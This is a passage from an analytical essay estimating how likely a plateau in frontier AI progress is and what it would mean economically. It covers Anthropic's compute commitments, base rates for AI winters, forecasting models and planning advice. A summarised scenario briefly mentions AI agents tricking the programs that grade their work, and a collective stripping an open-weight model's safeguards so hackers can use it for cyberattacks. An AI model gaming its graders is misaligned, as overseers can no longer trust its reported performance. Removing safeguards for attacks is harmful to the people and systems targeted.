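Cutting research by two-thirds lets the company halve its prices and still break even. In the last row, it loses money on every sale, so extra customers increase the loss. If the cost of serving customers also fell to a quarter, as it might after a year of better chips and algorithms, the loss in that row would shrink from 60 to about 4. The company's survival therefore depends on whether its costs fall as quickly as its prices.

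It also depends on whether the company can cut its research costs. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts Anthropic's agreements for computing capacity and equipment at $630 billion, of which it cannot cancel 70%, or $441 billion. That $441 billion is more than six years of revenue at the rate of the third quarter of 2026, when Anthropic took in $16.8 billion. If Anthropic had to pay it in equal amounts over ten years, it would owe about $44 billion a year. That is about twice its annual rate of spending on compute in the second quarter of 2026, but only slightly more than the $40 billion rate it had reached by the third. Over five years it would owe about $88 billion a year, which is more than its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate.

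Anthropic's customers have promised far less in return. In June 2026, they had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases, less than Anthropic's revenue for that quarter. Anthropic has been offering discounts to customers who sign multi-year contracts with minimum payments, and a plateau would make these contracts much more important to it. Anthropic could also use spare training capacity to serve customers, or rent it out, but other AI companies would probably have spare capacity too, so rents would be low.

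Companies might be slow to cut research even where they could, because nobody would know at first that a plateau had begun. A company that stopped training would lose badly if a rival then found a way to keep improving its models. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI. A company that believes this will not give up on research after one disappointing model. The high profits in the second row of the table would therefore probably arrive late, after rivals had started to push prices down.

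Anthropic has little past spending to recover. It had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz. But in a plateau, its shareholders could lose most of their money even if the company became very profitable. Tully reports that Anthropic expected a valuation of $1.8 to $2.0 trillion when it went public. If it kept 50% of its current annual revenue as profit before tax, as in the best row of the table, it would make about $34 billion a year, and $2 trillion would be about 60 times that. Investors pay such prices when they expect rapid growth.

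### What would change for buyers

Companies would benefit for longer from the money they spend setting up a tool and the time their developers spend learning to use it. A bank, for example, could connect an agent to its own test systems and write detailed instructions for its oldest programs.

Longer contracts would also make more sense in a plateau, but buyers would probably do better to wait until prices had settled. Suppose a company pays $1 million a year for a coding agent and its supplier offers 20% off for a fixed three-year contract, bringing the total to $2.4 million. If open-weight models catch up and the market price halves after one year, the company would pay only $2 million over the three years without the contract. Suppliers would therefore want to sign long contracts early in the plateau.

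Better checking of AI-written code might be the most valuable investment. For *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of coding agents broad scientific topics to work on. Within weeks, the agents had produced more than the two researchers could review in months. They warn that because institutions take years to change and models improve within months, a review policy designed for today's models will take effect only after other models have replaced them.

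During a plateau, a company could record the mistakes that one model makes, write automatic checks for the most common ones and use those checks for years. It could also measure how often serious errors get past its reviewers, and stop reviewing the kinds of changes that almost never cause trouble. But attackers would also have more time to study the same model, and a weakness in the code it typically writes could appear in thousands of companies' software.

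### A worked-out picture of a plateau

CFG's plateau scenario in *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, July 2025) describes a market much like this. In the scenario, developers run out of good internet data to train models on, and agents learn to trick the programs that grade their work. Investors become reluctant to pay for new data centres, partly because of a trade war and a looming American recession. By late 2026 progress has mostly stopped, and developers compress the best models into smaller versions that run on phones and laptops.

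In early 2027, an imaginary company called FrontierAI makes one last attempt to break through, using five times as much compute as any public model. The scenario then has two endings:

- **"A Bright Winter"**: the new model is only slightly better, AI shares collapse and many start-ups close or become consultancies. The largest companies survive because businesses and governments already depend on their products. Open-source alternatives keep prices low, and investors cautiously return during 2028.
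- **"Decentralised Mayhem"**: the new model is a success, so the plateau ends. An open-weight developer matches it within four months. A research collective then removes that model's safeguards, and hackers use the altered versions for a wave of cyberattacks.

Some of the scenario's predictions have held up well. One was that coding agents would be routine in software teams by mid-2026, and spending on them has since become the largest category of business spending on AI applications. Another was that open-weight models would stay close behind the leading models, although in the scenario an American company makes them, while the strongest ones in 2026 have come from China.

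Its account of the plateau itself is out of date. METR found in November 2026 that public models were still improving quickly, and funding has not run short. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion that month in the largest initial public offering on record, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

The order of events in "A Bright Winter" could still apply to a plateau that began later, but Özcan and colleagues may be too confident that the largest companies would be safe. In their scenario, the investment boom ends before companies have signed compute contracts as large as Anthropic's. If a plateau started in 2027 or 2028, the leading companies would be much larger and have many more customers, but they would also have hundreds of billions of dollars in payments that they could not cancel.

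### With and without a financial crash

If funding held up during a plateau, low prices could last for years. Google could pay for cheap coding tools with its advertising profits, and it has a reason to, since its share of business spending on direct access to models fell from 21% to 9% in a year, by Menlo's estimate. Anthropic and OpenAI have no comparable source of profit. They could raise money to match Google's prices, but their investors would be paying for a price war instead of better models. Buyers would benefit most from this kind of plateau, because they would have several suppliers to choose from and little risk that one would suddenly close.

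The Bank of England has warned that a crash could spread through AI companies' debts. In such a crash, buyers would have to worry about whether their supplier would survive. Independent toolmakers with small reserves would probably fail first, as many of the start-ups do in "A Bright Winter". Anthropic could hold out for some time because the share sale brought its cash to about $200 billion, but it owes more than twice that under contracts it cannot cancel. Businesses that had prepaid for several years could lose their money. Businesses that used open-weight models could move to another host within days or weeks, which may be the best reason to use one even at the same price as a closed model.

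After a crash, some prices could rise and others fall. Companies that had been selling below cost would have to charge more. OpenAI's revenue, for example, covered less than 40% of its costs in 2025. But bankrupt data centres would rent out their chips cheaply, making open-weight models cheaper to run. When the Lisp machine makers collapsed, customers were left with cheaper computers that ran the same programs. A crash in AI might similarly leave developers with cheaper agents, after some of the companies that trained them had gone out of business.

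Investors still seemed to distinguish between AI companies and the wider market in November 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that Anthropic's shares closed 17% above their offer price on their first day of trading, while US share indexes fell to seven-month lows. But those investors were buying shares in a company whose revenue had grown 45% in a quarter. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, calculates that Anthropic needs annual revenue of hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup its planned spending on compute. A plateau would make that revenue harder to reach, so funding that looks secure today might not last long after progress stopped.

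## How much probability a forecaster should give a plateau

The plateau scenario happens only if frontier models stop improving, and stay stalled for years, before AI can build software without people. Neither date is known. Forecasters have published many estimates of when AI will automate coding but hardly any of when progress will halt, so the usual starting point is how often AI winters have happened before.

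### What the past AI winters suggest

Suppose a new AI winter has the same unknown chance of starting in any year, and that a forecaster who hasn't yet looked at history considers every value of that chance equally likely. Under Laplace's rule of succession, after k winters in n years, the chance of one starting next year is

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

AI has had two winters in the 70 years since researchers founded the field in 1956, which gives 3/72, or about 4%. For a five-year forecast, the forecaster multiplies the chances of getting through each year. These rise slightly as the years pass, because each year without a winter suggests that winters are rarer:

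69/72 × 70/73 × 71/74 × 72/75 × 73/76 = 0.81

The chance of a new winter within five years is therefore about 19%. Starting the count in 2012, when neural networks set off the current boom, gives 14 years without a winter:

15/16 × 16/17 × 17/18 × 18/19 × 19/20 = 0.75

Applied to the 14-year record since 2012, the rule puts the chance at 25%, even though that record contains no winters. This is because the rule's starting assumption has the same effect as adding two imaginary years, one with a winter and one without. The imaginary winter makes little difference to a 70-year record with two real ones, but it is the only winter in the 14-year record. The Jeffreys prior, a weaker starting assumption that statisticians often use, adds only half a year of each kind. It gives 16% for the long record and 14% for the short one, so the rule's higher number since 2012 is not evidence that the risk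 has grown.

The choice of what to count matters even more:

| What the forecaster counts | Years | Events | Chance within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI winters since 1956 | 70 | 2 | 19% |
| The same, without the years already in a winter | 51 | 2 | 24% |
| Only the winter that began in 1987 | 70 | 1 | 13% |
| AI winters since 2012 | 14 | 0 | 25% |
| Halts in the progress of the whole field since 1956 | 70 | 0 | 7% |
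| Halts in the growth of time horizons since 2019 | 7 | 0 | 38% |

Only the last two rows count something like a plateau, and they give 7% and 38%. Base rates therefore rule out very little, but they are a useful check on anyone who is sure progress will or won't stop.

The chance of an AI winter is a poor estimate of the chance of a plateau, because past winters cut funding without stopping progress in the whole field. If there were a 19% chance of a winter within five years, and one winter in four stopped frontier models from improving for years, winters would add only about five percentage points to the chance of a plateau. The forecaster would still have to add the chance of a plateau while funding held up.

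Direct estimates of a funding collapse also vary widely. An older forum post, *The prospect of an AI winter*, gives a 5% chance that annual investment in AI will fall by at least half by 2030. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, one bettor puts the chance of a crash at roughly 25% and the other at about 4%. Both expect AI itself to develop gradually, so their disagreement is almost no help in estimating the chance of a plateau.

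### A race between a stall and automated coding

The simplest way to combine the two dates is to treat them as a race. Suppose stalls begin at a constant rate of s per year and the Automated Coder arrives at a constant rate of a. The chance that neither has happened after t years is e^(−(s+a)t), and adding up the chances of a stall at every later moment gives

P(stall first) = ∫ s · e^(−(s+a)t) dt = s / (s + a)

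If the median wait for an Automated Coder is M years, then a = 0.693/M. The table shows how often the stall wins.

| Median wait for an Automated Coder | s = 2% | s = 4% | s = 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3% | 5% | 10% |
| 2 years | 5% | 10% | 19% |
| 5 years | 13% | 22% | 37% |
| 10 years | 22% | 37% | 54% |

The middle column uses roughly the yearly chance of a new AI winter given by Laplace's rule, for want of a better estimate. Even if forecasters agreed on that number, the probability they give a plateau would differ almost fourfold between those who expect automated coding in two years and those who expect it in ten.

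These figures include short stalls, but the scenario requires one that lasts for years. If half of all stalls end within two years, and an ongoing stall has the same chance of ending each year, about 35% last at least three years. Stalls that long then begin at a rate of 0.35 × 4%, or 1.4% a year. Using this rate in the formula lowers the 10% to about 4% and the 37% to about 17%. If the median stall lasts five years instead of two, the results are 7% and 28%. Frontier models have not stalled before, so there are no past cases from which to estimate how long a stall would last.

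Constant rates are also misleading, because the risk of a stall will probably rise. Developers can still increase their compute quickly, but limits on money and chips may start to slow them around 2028. Suppose s is 2% for two years and 10% after that. With a two-year median for automated coding, the chance that a stall comes first is 14%, only slightly higher than the 10% under a constant rate, because coding is often automated before the risk goes up. With a ten-year median, the chance rises from 37% to 53%.

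The two rates are probably related as well. If current methods are close to their limit, a stall is more likely and automated coding is further away. Suppose a forecaster thinks a two-year and a ten-year median for automated coding are equally likely. If s is 4% in both cases, the average chance of a stall coming first is 23%. If s is 2% in the two-year case and 8% in the ten-year case, the average is 30%. A forecaster who estimates each rate separately and then combines them will underestimate the chance of a plateau.

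### What the expert panel's 28% means

The closest figure to an expert probability of a plateau comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with outstanding forecasting records). Its first survey, in summer 2025, described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. *Introducing LEAP*, the launch post, originally said that the average expert gave slow progress a 28% chance and rapid progress 23%.

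The slow-progress scenario still assumed that AI would improve. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots in some homes can load a dishwasher. GPT-5's time horizon at the time was a little over two hours, on tidier tasks than most freelance jobs. Critics complained that even this slowest option assumed a lot of progress. Panelists who expected AI to stop improving had to choose it as the closest match, so the 28% covers a plateau as well as several futures in which AI keeps improving.

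Nor was the 28% a probability. The survey asked what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the best description of what had happened. Suppose an expert thinks slow progress has a 10% chance. If it happens, the expert expects 80% of the panel to recognise it, and if it doesn't, 10% of the panel to choose it anyway. The expert's best answer is then

0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 10% = 17%

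The organisers had a sensible reason for the wording, since they can score a prediction about votes in 2030 even if people still disagree about which scenario came true. But at least one respondent later admitted answering the simpler question about probability, and others probably did too. The organisers have corrected their report and the launch post to describe the figures as expected shares of the vote. It is no longer clear what the 28% measures, so it shouldn't carry much weight.

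The panel's June 2026 update did not include a new figure for slow progress. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and expected this in 2050 if it happened. Allowing for the 20% chance that it doesn't happen moves the median to the late 2050s. But LEAP defines AGI as AI that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every occupation that is not mainly physical. This is much harder to achieve than an Automated Coder, so people can expect AGI in 2050 without expecting a plateau in coding.

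### Forecasts of automated coding

The AI Futures Project has published the most detailed dates, and they have moved a lot. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that in April 2026 the project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026).

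In August the AI Futures Project added two methods that do not depend on time horizons. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The forecasters prefer the other, which starts from how much AI speeds up coding at AI companies. If AI makes engineers u times as fast, this method assumes that u − 1 keeps doubling at a steady rate until u reaches about 20. Kokotajlo thinks a company would choose AI over its engineers at that point.

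| Speed-up in August 2026 | Doubling time of u − 1 | Wait until u = 20 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04, about the lowest Kokotajlo considers plausible | 5 months | 44 months | Spring 2030 |
| 2, Kokotajlo's estimate | 5 months | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 4, from a survey of Anthropic's employees | 3.5 months | 9 months | Mid-2027 |

A reader of the AI Futures Project's post quoted the full model, which also allows for AI speeding up its own development. Its median was October 2027, with an 80% range from November 2026 to May 2031. Another reader objected that making programmers faster doesn't show that AI could work without them. A third pointed out that revenue can keep rising through wider adoption even if the models stop improving. This is a serious problem for predicting a plateau, because the revenue method could keep forecasting automation long after progress had stopped.

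Brendan Halstead, another member of the group, gave a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. If it has not yet arrived, that implies about a 24% chance each year until 2030, but only 13% a year afterwards. Halstead would therefore take a failure to automate coding by 2030 as a sign that it is harder than it looked. The remaining 20% would include most long plateaus, along with worlds where progress is merely slow.

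In November, Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts earlier again, and all of them now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. This implies an Automated Coder by then too, since such a system would have to write its own code. The biggest reason for the change was METR's assessment of Anthropic, from which they infer that AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model put the chance of an effect that large by November at less than 4%. Either progress has changed sharply or the estimate is too high. Since METR gave a wide range and outsiders cannot check its most important evidence, a forecaster should probably not shift their dates as far as Lifland and colleagues did.

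In the debate that Patel published in November 2026, Ege Erdil gave a much later median of 2040, but his forecast was for full automation, which covers far more than software. Forecasts also depend heavily on how the question is worded. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour.

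All of the AI Futures Project's dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI. A pause agreed by governments would count as a plateau, so forecasters need another source for its probability. Prediction markets offer little help. A small play-money market, *Contingent on AI being perceived as a threat*, stood at 18% in October 2025 for people deliberately causing an AI winter before 2030. It pays out only if polls in three rich countries also show that most people see AI as a threat to humanity, and its creator will rely partly on opinion to judge whether development has slowed. Another market, *Will humans deliberately cause an AI winter?*, would count a halt of only 12 months as a winter.

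### Who has been wrong, and by how much

Predictions that AI was about to level off have a poor record. Models passed the four-hour limit in the OECD's stall scenario about four years early, and they passed the ceiling implied by Ge and colleagues' logistic curve within months. Gusev and Bernal Neira note that researchers have repeatedly measured something AI could not do, and newer models have then done it within months, though both accept that the trend could still stop.

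These failures should substantially lower the probability a forecaster gives the next such prediction, but not to near zero. Suppose a forecaster in 2019 thought a 20% and a 4% yearly chance of a stall were equally likely to be right. Seven years without a stall have a probability of 21% at the first rate and 75% at the second, so the forecaster should now give the 20% rate only a 22% chance of being right. This calculation assumes that the risk stays constant, but many sceptics expect it to rise when compute growth slows.

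Forecasters who expected progress to continue have often underestimated it. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would exceed 40. In February METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 14.5 hours, then lowered the estimate to about 12 in March after fixing an error in its calculations. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra concluded that the January forecast had been much too low and guessed that the longest time horizon would pass 100 hours by December.

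Much of the difference came from the choice of trend. From a starting point of five hours, the seven-month doubling time since 2019 gives about 16 hours after a year. The doubling time since 2024 gives 43 hours, and the doubling time for 2025 alone gives 54. Cotra decided that the most recent year would have been the best guide. But METR's estimate in November was 27 hours, close to the original forecast and far below the corrected one. This suggests that forecasters can overreact to a few months of fast progress, although it does not prove that Cotra was right the first time, because METR had switched to harder tasks by then, which may have lowered the estimate.

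Cotra's other predictions for 2026 were also more accurate than the title of that post implies. Cotra gave AI an 80% chance of doing each of five tasks by the end of the year, and a 20% chance of doing each of five harder ones. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), published in August, Cotra judged that AI had clearly done two of the easier tasks and probably a third, and had done one of the harder ones "in spirit". If the forecasts were well calibrated, AI should do about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by December, so the August count was not far off. Cotra thought milestones were arriving 30–50% sooner than predicted, with mathematics furthest ahead, but AI was still nowhere near organising a wedding for 100 guests.

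The LEAP panel also underestimated progress. In the spring survey, the median expert predicted that the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate would reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. METR reported 3.1 hours for a new Anthropic model on 8 May, before the survey closed.

Other forecasters have expected faster progress than occurred. Ryan Greenblatt had seen reasonably strong arguments that models might have a time horizon of eight hours by August 2025. He acknowledged in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that progress that year was faster than before but brought no such jump. The AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, had AI taking over coding early in 2027. When Lifland and Kokotajlo checked its numbers in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), they found that AI was progressing at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to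 75%. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, which is now very close, but Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of that at about 6%.

Recent forecasters on both sides have mostly got the speed of progress wrong, usually by less than a factor of two. This is reassuring for predictions a year or two ahead but is little help in predicting a plateau, because someone can predict the speed of progress well for years and still have no idea when it will end. Sarma and colleagues argue more broadly that the field has too few resolved forecasts to show whose probabilities deserve trust.

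### Putting the evidence together

For the next year or so, a forecaster should rely mostly on the recent trend, because time horizons are doubling every few months and companies have already paid for much of the compute they will use. Models of compute and money help to show when a stall will become more likely. The base rate covers causes that the trend and these models leave out, such as a war, a pause or an unexpected failure of current methods.

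The example below combines them. It divides the possibilities into three cases, based on how soon an Automated Coder would arrive if nothing interrupted progress. The stall rates include only halts of at least three years.

| Case | Weight | Median wait for an Automated Coder | Yearly chance of a long stall, 2027–2028 | Yearly chance after 2028 | Plateau begins first, by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
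| Fast | 40% | 1.5 years | 1% | 3% | 4% |
| Middle | 35% | 4 years | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| Slow | 25% | 12 years | 2% | 6% | 30% |
| All three | 100% | | | | 12% |

Under these weights, the chance of an Automated Coder by the start of 2030 is about even if no stall occurs. That is somewhat more cautious than Halstead was in August, which seems reasonable because the November update relied so much on a single assessment. The stall rates are judgments. They are only slightly higher after 2028 because compute may grow more slowly then, but slower growth would normally slow progress without ending it.

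On these assumptions, a plateau that begins before AI can build software alone has about a one-in-eight chance over the next ten years. Raising the weight of the slow case to 50% and lowering the fast case to 15% increases that chance to 19%. Putting 70% on the fast case and 10% on the slow one reduces it to about 8%. A forecaster could defend a number somewhat outside the range of 8% to 19%. But 50% would require both slow automation and a much greater risk of a stall than the record so far suggests, and 1% would require almost no chance of a stall from a war, a pause or an unknown technical limit.

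The slow case has only a quarter of the weight but contributes about 60% of the total. Evidence about how far AI is from doing a software engineer's whole job should therefore move the estimate at least as much as evidence about the next model's benchmark scores.

### Which observations should change the estimate

One disappointing model should change the probability of a plateau only a little. At the current pace, time horizons should triple in six months, so half a year without measurable improvement would be surprising. Suppose six months without improvement has an 80% chance if a stall has begun and a 5% chance otherwise, and that stalls begin at a rate of 2% a year. The chance that a stall began in the past six months is about 1% before the forecaster looks at any results, and about 14% if those months show no improvement. If a full year without improvement also has an 80% chance after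 a stall begins, but only a 1% chance otherwise, the probability that a stall began during such a year is about 62%.

The forecaster also has to check that the test can still distinguish better models from worse ones. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least once, and the uncertainty range for its time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. A model twice as good might have scored much the same. Scores that level off when few unsolved tasks remain are therefore weak evidence of a plateau. Strong evidence would be scores leveling off on new tasks that models still often fail.

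The strongest sign of a plateau would be a much larger training run that produced little improvement, especially if this happened at two or more companies. Two other signs would be almost as strong: the share of real work that agents complete at AI companies stops rising, or engineers stop getting faster at approving agents' changes. Falling share prices and cancelled data centres should count for less because they are indirect evidence.

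Some observations would make a plateau before automation less likely. Sarma and colleagues suggest reconsidering slow forecasts if AI can complete software projects of several weeks by itself, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. It would be stronger evidence than either if a company laid off most of its engineers and still shipped equally good software, because that is close to the decision that defines an Automated Coder.

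### Planning for both outcomes

Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts to prepare for several possible futures instead of arguing over exact probabilities. That is good advice for governments, which prepare for many unlikely emergencies, but an employer with a limited budget still needs a rough probability. A precaution is worth paying for if it costs less than the probability of the event multiplied by the loss it would prevent.

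Suppose a company could keep hiring junior developers for an extra $1 million a year, and that each year's hires would save it $10 million in a plateau, when experienced engineers would be scarce. If the juniors were useful only in a plateau, hiring them would pay for itself if the probability of a plateau were above 10%. That threshold is below the estimate of 12% but within the range of 8% to 19%, so the company cannot decide by forecasting more carefully. It could hire half as many juniors and review the decision every year. The juniors would also be useful if AI kept improving but took ten years to automate coding, so the threshold is probably lower than 10%.

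Sarma and colleagues also suggest that workforce policy can wait for observed changes in the labour market. This works for retraining or unemployment support, which governments can expand once jobs start to disappear, but it works less well for training senior engineers, which has to start years before a shortage is visible.
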